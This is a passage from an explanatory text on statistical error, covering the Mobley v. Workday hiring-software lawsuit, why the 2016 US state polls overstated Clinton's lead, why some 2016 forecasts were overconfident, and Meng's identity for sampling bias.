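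According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday lost two more rulings that summer. On 22 June 2026 the judge refused to remove claims under California law. On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over whether federal age law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. She has not yet decided whether to approve a class, though Gao and colleagues' statement that Workday "must face class-action claims" could suggest that she has approved one.

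The plaintiffs are now seeking that approval for classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's two replies of 10 November. One opposes the classes, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. The other asks the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The judge will hear both on 9 March 2027.

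The dispute covers three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that the software ever scored most of the people who joined the group bringing age claims. If so, a rejection by an employer that uses Workday does not by itself show that an algorithm was involved.

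Workday also argues, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People join a lawsuit like this because employers have turned them down, so their experiences would look much the same whether the software was harmless or had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. A useful comparison would also need the records of successful applicants.

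Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data handed over in the case doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. These are one side's descriptions of the evidence. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

### Who actually gets interviewed

Data from real hiring could show whether the effects in these tests reach applicants, but it is scarce and hard to interpret. The largest field experiments measure an employer's whole hiring process. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline and others that sent more than 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points. If some of the employers used screening software, that figure combines the software's effects with the recruiters'.

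Employers' records, like Amazon's performance reviews, don't show how rejected applicants would have done. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment that gets around part of this problem. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which candidates would pass its interviews, then used it to override experienced human screeners in randomly chosen cases. The company could therefore interview some candidates the screeners would have rejected and see how they did. The experiment still depends on the interviewers' judgement, so a bias they shared with the training data would make the algorithm look better than it was.

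Another approach is to interview some people precisely because the records say little about applicants like them. HR Dive's *MIT: Hiring algorithm design could impact candidate diversity, quality* (2020) reports on a working paper whose researchers built three algorithms to choose candidates for first-round interviews for high-paying jobs. Conventional training on past outcomes significantly reduced the number of Black applicants selected. The third algorithm used a different rule, known as an upper confidence bound:

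score = predicted chance of success + bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus is larger for candidates with unusual backgrounds, because the model has fewer similar cases to learn from. As the employer interviews more of them, the uncertainty and the bonus both shrink. HR Dive reports that algorithms of this kind may improve both the diversity and the quality of the candidates chosen. But the employer has to give some early interviews to people with a lower predicted chance of success to find out whether the predictions were right.

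## The 2016 polls: which voters were missing and why it mattered

Pollsters can check their work better than employers can, because an election also counts the votes of people who never answered a survey. Polls of the 2016 US presidential election had a large error, and the main attempt to explain it was *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, May 2017), a review for the pollsters' professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). Several of its 13 authors had run election polls that year, so pollsters were partly evaluating their own work.

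### What the polls got wrong

National polls did well. On average they had Clinton about 3 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. The typical final poll missed her lead by 2.2 points, half the average miss since 1936. (A lead is the gap between two candidates, so it changes by two points when one voter in a hundred switches sides.)

But the states decide the presidency, and state polls had their worst year since at least 2000. Kennedy and colleagues examined 423 polls from the last 13 days of the campaign and found that they missed by an average of 5.1 points. Polls put Clinton about three points ahead in Pennsylvania and Michigan, and between 2 and 12 points ahead in Wisconsin. Trump won all three, by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. Forecasts that used those polls had given Clinton a 71 to 99 percent chance of winning.

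The race was too close for any poll to reliably pick the winner, so picking the wrong one is weak evidence that a poll was flawed. The direction of the errors is better evidence. If the errors had come only from chance in whom pollsters reached, some polls would have overstated Clinton's lead and others would have understated it. But all 13 late polls in Wisconsin overstated it, by an average of 6.5 points. Averaging polls doesn't remove a shared error like this, which pushes many of them the same way.

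State polls had not consistently favoured Democrats. In 2000 and 2012 they leaned about two points towards Republicans, so the 2016 error needs an explanation specific to that year.

### How weighting works

A poll's respondents never match the electorate exactly, so pollsters use weighting, which counts some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that graduates make up 60 percent of a sample but only 45 percent of voters. Graduates favour Clinton by 15 points, and everyone else favours Trump by 8. The raw sample gives Clinton a lead of

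0.60 × 15 − 0.40 × 8 = 5.8 points.

To correct it, the pollster counts each graduate as 45/60, or 0.75 of a person, and each non-graduate as 55/40, or 1.375. The lead becomes

0.45 × 15 − 0.55 × 8 = 2.35 points.

The 3.45-point error is the graduates' excess share of the sample (15 percentage points) multiplied by the difference between the two groups' leads (15 + 8 = 23 points). The error is zero if either of these is zero, so a pollster can have far too many graduates and still get the right answer if graduates vote like everyone else.

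After this weighting, 1,000 interviews are only about as precise as 914 from a sample that needed no weighting. The method also relies on the assumption that the non-graduates who answered would vote like those who didn't. If those who answered lean more towards Clinton, counting them more heavily won't make up for the missing Trump voters.

### Why a skew that used to be harmless stopped being so

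Graduates have long been more willing than other people to answer surveys. *A 2016 Review*, Cohn's (2017) analysis for the *New York Times*, reports that in a typical 2016 poll, slightly over half of the people who said they were likely to vote had a degree. Among people who did vote, the figure was 40 percent, according to census data.

The difference in 2016 was how graduates voted. Cohn reports that they had preferred Barack Obama by four points in 2012, while pre-election polls in 2016 showed them preferring Clinton by 25. Cohn estimates that leaving out education weights added around four points to her lead in a typical national survey. The rule from the invented example gives nearly the same figure. If Clinton led by 3 points overall and by 25 among the 40 percent with degrees, Trump must have led by about 12 among the rest. Ten too many graduates per hundred respondents would then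 add 0.10 × 37, or 3.7 points, to Clinton's lead.

Comparing only graduates with non-graduates hides differences within each group. Exit polls, which question people as they leave the polling station, show that in 2012 the least and most educated voters both backed Obama heavily, while those in between split about evenly. In 2016, support for Clinton rose steadily with education. Another invented example shows how this change affects a poll that samples too many educated people.

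| Education | Share of voters | Share of sample | Democrat's lead, 2012 pattern | Democrat's lead, 2016 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 30% | 20% | +10 | −10 |
| Some college | 30% | 27% | 0 | −5 |
| Bachelor's degree | 25% | 30% | 0 | +10 |
| Postgraduate degree | 15% | 23% | +12 | +20 |
| **Lead among voters** | | | **4.8** | **1.0** |
| **Lead in the raw sample** | | | **4.8** | **4.3** |

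Under the 2012 pattern, the sample's extra postgraduates offset its missing voters who never went to college. Under the 2016 pattern, the same sample is off by more than three points. The real educational divide may have been wider than the exit poll showed. *Predicting 2016 State Election Results*, which models the vote from survey data, estimates stronger support for Clinton among educated white voters than the exit poll did.

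In this sense the polls relied on an association that stopped holding. Pollsters who did not adjust for education used the lead in their sample to estimate the lead among voters, which worked as long as postgraduates happened to vote like people with little schooling. As with the cows and camels, testing the method on more cases of the old kind, here past elections, could not have revealed the weakness. But no algorithm picked the misleading feature, as one does in a trained model.

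### Tests of the education explanation

Two state pollsters later reweighted their 2016 polls by education, which they had originally left out. One of them, Andrew Smith, who directed the University of New Hampshire's poll, had adjusted for age, gender and region. He told the AAPOR committee that adjusting for education had made no difference in earlier years and that his polls had consistently been the state's most accurate. His last poll of 2016 gave Clinton an 11-point lead in New Hampshire. When he added the education weight, the poll showed a tie. Clinton won the state by 0.4 points.

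Michigan State University's poll had Clinton 17 points ahead in Michigan, which she narrowly lost. Weighting by education cut the lead to 10 points. Most of the interviews took place before mid-October, so the poll also missed any later shift in support.

Both of these large corrections come from polls with unusually large errors, where we would expect to find an unusually large fault. The New Hampshire correction is almost three times Cohn's estimate for a typical national survey. Luck also helped bring the corrected New Hampshire poll so close to the result, since the lead in a poll of 707 people can easily be off by seven points by chance.

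A third case, SurveyMonkey's online polls, had a smaller error before weighting, and the company did weight by education. In Wisconsin, its raw data overstated Clinton's lead by 10 points and its weighted data by 3. Kennedy and colleagues found that the weights mainly corrected for education. Finer education categories mattered much less. When they split education into five levels instead of three in four national polls, the estimates moved by less than 0.4 points on average and did not consistently improve.

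The committee then checked how many pollsters had made the adjustment, using each firm's last poll from the final two weeks.

| Polls of | Share that weighted by education | Number of polls |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 18% | 11 |
| Wisconsin | 27% | 11 |
| North Carolina | 29% | 14 |
| Florida | 31% | 16 |
| Pennsylvania | 33% | 18 |
| Ohio | 36% | 11 |
| The whole country | 52% | 21 |

The committee couldn't find out whether roughly 20 of these 102 polls had been weighted by education. It assumed they had not, because similar firms that disclosed their methods almost never made this adjustment. National polls made it more often and were more accurate. Courtney Kennedy, who chaired the committee, said in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2017) that many in the field had assumed everybody was weighting by education.

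The omission arose because many state pollsters took their samples from voter registration files, which list age, gender, address and past turnout but not education. In Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, only about half of the firms that ran automated telephone polls, or robopolls, appear to have asked about education. *An Evaluation of the 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a journal version of the review with newer census data, puts graduates at 36 to 38 percent of voters in those three states. They made up 48 to 57 percent of the sample in the robopolls that reported the figure.

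### Results that don't fit

Those robopolls were among the best polls of the year, though they should have been among the worst if education were the whole explanation. In the closely fought states, polls that used only automated calls overstated Clinton's lead by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for polls with live interviewers and 3.2 for online polls.

A second gap in the sample may have hidden the effect of the first. US law bars automated calls to mobile phones, and about half of adults had no landline. The people these polls missed were younger, less often white and more likely to vote Democratic, so leaving them out would have offset the surplus of graduates. Kennedy and colleagues add that Republican-affiliated firms ran many of the robopolls and may have assumed a more Republican turnout. Robopolls had done no better than other polls in 2008 and 2012, which suggests that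 their success in 2016 was partly luck.

Online polls also raise doubts about how much weighting by education mattered. Five online firms published late estimates for the same seven contests. Three weighted by education and two didn't, but the two groups had about the same average error. The comparison is crude because the firms also differed in how they found respondents and worded questions, but an effect as large as New Hampshire's should have been visible.

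Perhaps the most awkward evidence comes from Cohn, who notes that CNN, Quinnipiac University and Marquette University all used live interviewers and education weights in late polls of Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and still had Clinton ahead by four to six points. Trump won each state by about a point or less, so these polls were off by roughly five to seven points, no better than the average for all polls there.

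The polls may instead have missed Trump supporters of every level of education. Kennedy and colleagues checked whether polls under-represented the places where he was most popular. Counties that Trump won by at least 40 points hold 13 percent of the US population. Their residents made up 16 percent of the sample in an October CNN poll and 13 percent of the people Pew Research Center interviewed by telephone during 2016, before any weighting. Rural counties were not under-represented either. This rules out the simple explanation that pollsters failed to reach strongly pro-Trump areas, but it covers only two sets of telephone interviews. It also doesn't show that the people who answered in those areas voted like their neighbours who hung up.

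Analysts at Civis, a Democratic data firm, suspected that Trump's voters were less involved in their communities and so less inclined to take surveys. People who volunteer and trust others do answer surveys more often. But Cohn cites a Pew report in which Trump did better among white voters who were active in civic life, and SurveyMonkey found that weighting by volunteering made no meaningful difference.

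The *New York Times* and Siena College found some direct evidence of a partisan gap in who answered their polls. They sampled from registration files, so they knew the party of people who refused, and registered Democrats were more likely to respond than registered Republicans. Unlike most public pollsters, they could correct for this. Cohn cautions that such gaps appear and disappear with the news, and that two of the three final surveys followed a debate that had gone well for Clinton.

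### Voters who decided late

A poll can be accurate when it is taken but miss the result because some voters decide later. In the exit poll, 14 percent of Wisconsin's voters said they had made their choice in the final week, and they chose Trump by 59 percent to 30. Kennedy and colleagues report an estimate that late deciders moved the result 4.3 points in his favour there, 2.3 in Pennsylvania, 2.0 in Florida and 1.4 in Michigan. The national figure was 0.8, which would help explain why the national polls were more accurate.

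These figures depend on people remembering when they decided and saying truthfully whom they chose. Cohn notes that people tend to overstate their support for the winner after an election.

A study by Pew Research Center avoided the first problem by interviewing the same people before and after the election. Of 1,254 voters, 11 percent reported a vote that differed from their earlier answer, which is a normal rate. Voters who change usually split about evenly between the parties, but this time they favoured Trump by 16 points. Clinton's lead in the full sample fell from six points to four. The 16-point figure is imprecise because it comes from only 135 people, but it is in the same direction as the exit poll result.

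If opinion moved late, later polls should have been more accurate, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the closely fought states, polls centred on the last five days overstated Clinton's lead slightly more than those from the week before. Only the 22 polls centred on the last three and a half days were more accurate, overstating her lead by an average of 1.4 points.

It is also unclear what would have changed voters' minds. On 28 October the FBI director announced a review of new evidence about Clinton's emails. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that the announcement briefly cost her about two points, but her lead in national tracking polls had begun to shrink several days earlier.

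### Who turned out

Pollsters must also guess which respondents will vote, and many use the previous election as a guide. That was risky in 2016 because turnout among African Americans, Clinton's strongest supporters, fell by seven percentage points.

The raw data from CNN's Florida poll matched the result almost exactly, but adjusting it for the expected electorate made the poll less accurate. The adjustment raised Black respondents' share of the sample from 10 to 14 percent. Because they favoured Clinton by 92 points, this helped push her lead about three points too high. The same adjustment would probably have improved the poll in a year with higher Democratic turnout. Here too, a past pattern failed to carry over, although this time the pollster introduced it through the weighting.

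Polls that sampled from voter files allow a more direct check, because researchers can look up who voted. In an Ohio poll by the Democratic firm TargetSmart, removing people who had not voted raised Trump's share of the two-party vote from 51 to 53 percent, closer to the 54 percent he received. Cohn reports that all three public analyses of this kind found that turnout was modestly better for Trump than the polls had predicted. But across the wider group of polls that the AAPOR committee could reanalyse, likely-voter models improved accuracy about as often as they reduced it.

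### Hidden supporters

Polls with live interviewers overstated Clinton's lead by less than online polls did. This is evidence against an explanation that many commentators suspected during the campaign, that some voters were too embarrassed to tell a stranger they supported Trump. If they had been, Trump should have done worse with live interviewers than in polls that people completed alone.

If Trump's supporters had been ashamed to tell pollsters they backed him, he should have beaten his polls by more than other Republicans beat theirs, since few people would have been ashamed of backing an ordinary Senate candidate. In 24 late polls with live interviewers, Trump beat his polling by 1.4 points and Republican Senate candidates beat theirs by 1.3. The race and gender of interviewers also made no difference to people's answers after Kennedy and colleagues controlled for respondents' characteristics.

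Two experiments came closer to isolating the effect of embarrassment. The polling firm Morning Consult randomly assigned voters to answer online or by telephone. Clinton led by three points online and five by telephone. That difference was small enough to be chance, although it was clearer among well-educated and wealthier voters. Pew ran a similar experiment in early 2017 and found no significant difference on any of four questions about Trump. Kennedy and colleagues concluded in the journal version that hidden support might account for a percentage point or two at most.

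Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017), in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls*, disagree, at least about October. About 20 percent of the people in their two national surveys that month named neither Clinton nor Trump as their choice. The surveys also asked respondents which of the two they would call more truthful if they had to choose. People who stated a preference named the same candidate as more truthful at least 94 percent of the time. Using this answer in place of the stated vote brought Trump's share to within one point of the final result, a month before the election.

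They also repeated the Senate comparison with early October polls from 14 states, and in ten of those states Trump underperformed the Republican Senate candidate. They argue that the AAPOR committee found nothing because it looked only at the last two weeks, when hidden supporters had already revealed their support.

If these voters had declared their support for Trump by November, hidden support can't explain why the final state polls were wrong. Enns and colleagues also say they can't exclude a simpler reading, that these people were undecided in October but already leaning towards Trump. Their evidence counts more against the idea that either candidate could have won over the late deciders than against the education explanation.

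One pollster, the Republican-affiliated Trafalgar Group, acted on the theory by asking people how their neighbours would vote as well as how they would vote themselves. It was the only pollster to correctly put Trump ahead in both Michigan and Pennsylvania, but it overstated his support in all six closely fought states where it polled. It also sampled people who hadn't voted for years, and appears not to have asked about education. The neighbour question may have uncovered hidden Trump supporters, or it may have added a few points for Trump that happened to offset a surplus of graduates in its sample.

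### How much each cause can carry

We can roughly estimate how much of the polling error the two best-supported causes explain. If every poll without education weights overstated Clinton's lead by Cohn's four points, the average overstatement in a state is four points multiplied by the share of its polls that lacked those weights. The next column repeats the exit-poll estimates for late deciders.

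| State | Average overstatement of Clinton's lead | Missing education weights, at most | Late deciders | Sum of the two causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 6.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Michigan | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Florida | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

In the three northern states, the two causes are more than enough to explain the polling error without turnout or hidden supporters. Florida is a reason to doubt the sum of their effects, because the same reasoning predicts an error there almost four times the real one. Either the estimates are too high or something in Florida shifted the polls the other way, as the missing mobile phones may have done. Cohn also notes that the education effect is smaller when pollsters weight by party registration or past turnout.

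The calculation doesn't explain why careful polls that weighted by education were still off by five to seven points. Late deciders could account for most of that error in Wisconsin. In Pennsylvania they would leave at least two points, and perhaps more than four, to be explained by turnout, hidden support or Trump voters who wouldn't take part in polls. Ballot order, which some commentators blamed, accounts for about a third of a point.

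Better data could have narrowed this down. Robopoll firms, which were involved in about 40 percent of state polls, refused or ignored the committee's requests for their raw interviews, so nobody could reweight them the way Smith reweighted his. The committee also tried to compare polls with and without education weights across states, but gave up because there were too few polls.

The remaining uncertainty is about people who refused to be interviewed, and more records from pollsters would not fully resolve it. If non-graduates who supported Trump were less willing to answer than those who supported Clinton, every pollster could weight by education and still be wrong in the same direction at the next election.

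## The 2016 forecasts: how a small lead became near certainty

Skewed polls explain why forecasters expected Clinton to win, but not why some were almost certain. One forecaster put her lead in the states that decided the election at only about two points. Working from leads like that, forecasters gave her chances of winning that ranged from 71 to more than 99 percent. They used much the same polls, so most of the difference came from their assumptions about how wrong the polls could be.

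### From a lead to a probability

Forecasters usually average each state's polls to estimate the lead there, then decide how far the result might differ from that estimate. A computer draws a random error for each state, adds it to the lead, and gives the state's electoral votes to whoever comes out ahead. It repeats this thousands of times. A candidate's chance of winning is the share of these simulated elections in which they get at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes.

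Teaching slides from Brown University work through one state, using a poll of 953 likely Michigan voters that had Clinton ahead by 47 percent to 41. The slides assume that each candidate's share has a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 3.2 points. If the two shares vary independently, the standard deviation of the lead is

√(3.2² + 3.2²) = 4.5 points,

which gives Clinton a 91 percent chance of winning the state. The slides also try doubling and quadrupling this error, which lowers her chance to 75 and 63 percent. If luck in who answered the poll were the only source of error, the standard deviation would be about 3 points and her chance 98 percent. The same six-point lead can therefore support any of these four probabilities.

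### When states miss together

A forecaster also has to decide whether the errors in different states are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Clinton leads by 2 points in nine equal states and needs to win five. If each lead has an error of 4 points, she has a 69 percent chance in each state. With independent errors, she wins at least five states 89 percent of the time, because errors in her favor in some states tend to offset errors against her in others. If a single error affects all nine equally, she wins all of them or none, and her chance stays at 69 percent. Treating shared errors as independent counts the same evidence several times, much as naive Bayes did with the five résumé terms.

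FiveThirtyEight, the site that Nate Silver founded, allowed for shared error. On election morning it gave Trump a 21.1 percent chance in Michigan, 23.0 percent in Pennsylvania and 16.5 percent in Wisconsin. If the three results were independent, his chance of winning all of them would be

0.211 × 0.230 × 0.165 = 0.008,

or 1 in 125. If the states moved in perfect step, he would win the other two whenever he won Wisconsin, his weakest, so the chance would be 16.5 percent.

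In Chance's *Epic Fail?*, the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett used past elections to estimate where the truth lay between these extremes. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 elections, so he put the chance of a split at 2 in 12. If x is the chance that Trump wins both,

0.230 + 0.165 − 2x = 2/12,

which makes x 11.4 percent. Michigan had sided with the other two in all ten of those elections, so Barnett used the same figure for all three states. Starting from other pairs of states, he settled on roughly 1 in 9. Twelve elections are thin evidence, and states that vote alike don't necessarily have polls that err alike. But the estimate is much closer to 16.5 percent than to 0.8.

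Shared error can lower the trailing candidate's chance of winning at least one of several states. Trump's chance of winning at least one of the three states would be 49 percent if they were independent, but about one in three by Barnett's method. One would have been enough, because he won 260 electoral votes elsewhere. But to reach those 260, he also needed Florida and North Carolina, where Clinton led by 1.8 and 1.6 points in the averages reported in HuffPost's *Pollsters And Forecasters Had A Rough Night*. Shared error made it more likely that he would win the states he needed together.

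### Similar polls, different certainty

FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Clinton a 71.4 percent chance. The *New York Times* gave her 85 percent the day before the election, Drew Linzer of the forecasting site Votamatic gave her 88 percent, and HuffPost gave her 98 percent. The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, had put her at 98 to 99 percent for some time, though Wang's last page gave 93 percent under a revised assumption. The Conversation reports that prediction markets ranged from 75 to 89 percent.

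The forecasters disagreed much less about the likely result. Linzer writes in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that every poll-based model's best guess was that Clinton would win 323 electoral votes. Princeton Election Consortium's model downloaded state polls from HuffPost's collection, according to its *The Presidential Meta-Analysis for 2016*. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) reports that FiveThirtyEight missed the two parties' shares of the national vote by 0.8 points and Princeton by 0.9.

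A simple calculation shows how much the assumed error matters. It treats the election as a single lead with one shared error, which follows a bell curve.

| Lead | Chance of winning, if the standard deviation is 1 point | If it is 2 points | If it is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 2 points | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 5 points | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Wang summed up the race with a similar number, the Meta-Margin, which is how far every poll would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. In *Final Projections 2016* he put it at 2.2 points in Clinton's favour. That December, he estimated on the Princeton Election Consortium site that he had assumed a shared error of less than one point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. In the simple calculation, a lead of 2.2 points with an error of 4 gives Clinton a 71 percent chance of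 winning, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's forecast, though its model was far more complicated.

The shape of the error curve also affects the forecast, especially for long shots. Wang reached his final 93 percent using an error of 1.1 points and a curve that allows more large misses than a bell curve. A bell curve would have given 98 percent. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* gives the example of a lead three times the standard error, where the chance of winning is 99.9 percent with a bell curve and 98 percent with a thicker-tailed one. The thicker tails make an upset roughly fifteen times as likely. There have been too few upsets to show which curve is right.

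State forecasts could also turn a small lead into a high probability. Daily Kos' *Election 2016 forecast* (2016) gave Clinton an 88 percent chance of winning Florida, where its averages had her ahead by 46 to 45. If that lead was exactly one point, the forecast implies an error of only about 0.85 points. The published figures are rounded, though, so the lead could have been nearly two points and the implied error about twice as large.

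The choice of polls also made some difference. The website RealClearPolitics, which averages polls without stating a probability, had Clinton winning by just 272 electoral votes to 266. Barnett turned its averages into a forecast by merging each state's polls into one large sample. He assumed that sampling was the only source of error and that the states were independent, yet Trump won 29 percent of his simulations. This matched FiveThirtyEight's figure only by coincidence. RealClearPolitics included automated landline polls, which HuffPost left out, and its averages were closer to a tie, so a forecast based on them could give a moderate probability even without a sound treatment of error.

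### What the forecasters said afterwards

Two days before the election, in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* (2016), Wang explained that his forecast depended on one number, the likely error in the Meta-Margin. He had assumed a small error because the Meta-Margin had missed by about 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections. He thought 91 percent was about as low as his method could plausibly go. To match FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty, he would have had to assume an error of 5 points, and he could find no precedent for a miss that large against the front-runner.

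On election night he wrote in *Looking ahead* (2016) that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five: "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure." In December he added that his estimate of this error had seemed a minor setting when he built the model. He had also programmed the estimate to shrink as election day approached, which pushed Clinton's probability up.

In a later account on the Princeton Election Consortium site, written before the 2020 election, Wang again called the setting a mistake and said that an error of two points would have given Clinton a 68 percent chance. That figure assumes a lead of 1.1 points, but his final 2016 page gives a lead of 2.2 points and an error of 1.1. With that lead, his model gives Clinton a chance of about 82 percent if the error is two points and 69 percent if it is four. Wang may have confused the lead with the error. Or he may have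 switched from the lead to one candidate's share of the vote, which would halve both numbers, and the 68 percent would still be correct.

Natalie Jackson, who ran HuffPost's forecast, changed her explanation of its error over time. Just after the election, she wrote on HuffPost that the model's structure was sound and the polls were wrong, though she admitted that she had trusted them too much and that Silver had been right to warn of shared errors. By 2020, in an article for the Center for Politics, she put more of the blame on the model. Its main allowance for uncertainty shrank with the number of days left, so Clinton's chance rose from 84 percent in early October to 98 percent even as some polls showed the race tightening.

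Jackson had resisted adding further sources of error because she considered them subjective. But leaving out an error of unknown size means assuming it is zero, which is also a judgement. She concluded that forecasters who refuse to make such judgements "will underestimate error".

Linzer put more emphasis on the polls. His averages had Clinton ahead by 5 points in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and by 7 in Michigan, and across all states Trump beat the averages by 5 points. He reran the model without the two firms that had supplied 29 percent of his polls, and the forecast barely changed. He argued that no reasonable reading of the polls could have made Trump the favourite. He thought FiveThirtyEight's forecast was closer to 50 percent because it trusted the polls less, not because it had seen something in the data that others missed.

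Silver defended that caution in Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling*. The final national averages had Clinton ahead by about 46 to 43, while many polls in 2012 had Obama ahead by 49 to 46 or 50 to 47. The lead was the same size, but more voters were uncommitted in 2016. Linzer agreed that these voters, as many as 12 percent, should have made most forecasts, including his own, less certain. FiveThirtyEight had been less cautious in 2012, when it gave Mitt Romney only a 9 percent chance, according to Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016).

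### Two separate faults

The skew in the polls and the overconfidence in the forecasts were separate faults. Missing education weights and late deciders may explain why the polls overstated Clinton's lead, but they don't explain why, given similar leads, one forecaster put her chance of winning at 71 percent and another at 99. The overconfidence came from a modeller's choice of a small value for the error, or of a rule that produced one, rather than from a spurious correlation.

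Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* illustrates the difference with two simple models of a state like Michigan, where Clinton led by about 3.5 points. One gave her a 70 percent chance and the other 99 percent. Correcting both for a four-point overstatement of her lead would have lowered her chances to 47 and 37 percent. The skew in the polls made her the favourite in both models, and the assumed error determined how strong a favourite she was in each. Nobody knew the direction of the skew in advance, so forecasters could only have assumed a larger error, which would still have left Clinton ahead. Wang likewise wrote in a comment under *Politics & Polls #20* (2016) that no rule would have put Trump above 50 percent.

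### What past polls had already shown

Forecasters could have checked their assumptions against earlier polls. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in one candidate's share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins of error implied. Because a point gained by one candidate is a point lost by the other, the typical error in the lead was 7 points.

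They modelled each poll, in simplified form, as

poll result = election result + error shared by all polls of that race + the poll's own error.

Averaging more polls shrinks only the last term and leaves the shared error, which averaged about 2 percentage points for Senate and governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. Polls of different races in the same state also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5.

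The presidential figure is the relevant one for a 2016 forecast. Assuming a bell curve, an average shared error of 1.2 points in a candidate's share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points in the lead. If all of that error were common to every state, a lead of 2.2 points would give a 77 percent chance of winning. If only half its variance were common, the chance would be about 85 percent, before allowing for each state's own error. Both chances are well below 98 percent, and the error estimate behind them uses only elections before 2016.

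Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's authors, agreed in the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026) that twice the stated margin of error was a convenient summary but a poor general rule. A larger sample shrinks the stated margin but not the bias, so a huge online poll can miss by many times its margin. Presidential polls had also done better than the rest. Their 95 percent intervals contained the result 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for Senate polls.

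The more confident forecasters can also point out that 2016 was unusual. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) extended the same model and found much more bias in 2016 than in the previous presidential elections. It attributed a sizeable part of the increase to undecided voters. Forecasters relying only on past errors would therefore have expected a smaller miss. But the polls showed the undecided voters before the election, so forecasters could have widened their margins of error to account for them.

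### Whether one election can prove a probability wrong

Even a favourite with a 99 percent chance sometimes loses, so the usual approach is to judge a forecaster by calibration over many races.

Grimmer and colleagues show how long it would take to tell presidential forecasters apart by their records. They imagined a forecaster who calls 75 percent of winners correctly and a pundit who flips a coin. The forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of holding the better record. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated 89 percent forecast from an 85 percent one would take 2,588 years.

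State results help less than their number suggests, because the states err together. If N is the number of states, and ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's errors in any two of them, one election provides as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent contests, which follows from a formula in their paper. With 51 contests and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.6. Adding every county in the country could never raise it above five. The same limit weakens a point that Simply Statistics made in FiveThirtyEight's favour, that 15 of 16 state results fell inside its uncertainty bands. Forecasters could add House and Senate races to their record, but Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill there carries over to presidential elections.

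In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman (2024) agrees that accuracy alone can't identify the best of several reasonable forecasts, including the *Economist*'s, which he helps to produce. But he thinks the evidence is enough to reject the 99 percent forecasts of 2016, and blames them on a failure to appreciate that polls have errors other than sampling error. He also objects to scoring elections only as wins and losses, because the size of the miss is far more informative.

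The 2016 forecasts support his view. Trump's victory was about 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under one that gave Clinton a 99 percent chance. Going only by who won, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now strongly favour FiveThirtyEight's, though the same reasoning would also favour anyone who had picked Trump on a hunch. The size of the miss is harder to attribute to luck. Wang himself estimated that the shared error was five times what he had assumed. Under a bell curve, a miss that large would occur less than once in a million elections, and under his thicker-tailed curve, about once in 65. If he had assumed an error of four points, the same miss would be expected in about one election in three.

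The result is much weaker evidence of whether 71 percent was the right figure. Trump's victory favours a forecast of 60 percent for Clinton over one of 71 percent by only 1.4 to 1, and 71 over 80 by about the same ratio.

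## Polls from 2016 to 2026: whether more data or better weighting fixed the error

After 2016, pollsters could interview more people or adjust their samples better. More interviews would have done little, as simple algebra shows. Most pollsters changed their adjustments instead, and later elections show how well that worked.

### Why more interviews don't help

A sample's average can differ from the population's for three reasons, which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, combined in one identity:

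sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

If the average is Donald Trump's share of support, each supporter counts as 1 and everyone else as 0. The first factor, ρ, called the data defect correlation, is then the correlation across the whole population between answering the poll and supporting Trump. It is zero if his supporters are as likely to answer as other people, and negative if they are less likely.

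The second factor depends on f, the share of the population in the sample. This factor is about 10 if the sample includes 1 percent of the population, 1 if it includes half, and zero if it includes everyone. The third factor, σ, is the standard deviation of support. It is 0.5 when the population is evenly divided and zero when everyone agrees, in which case one interview would be enough.

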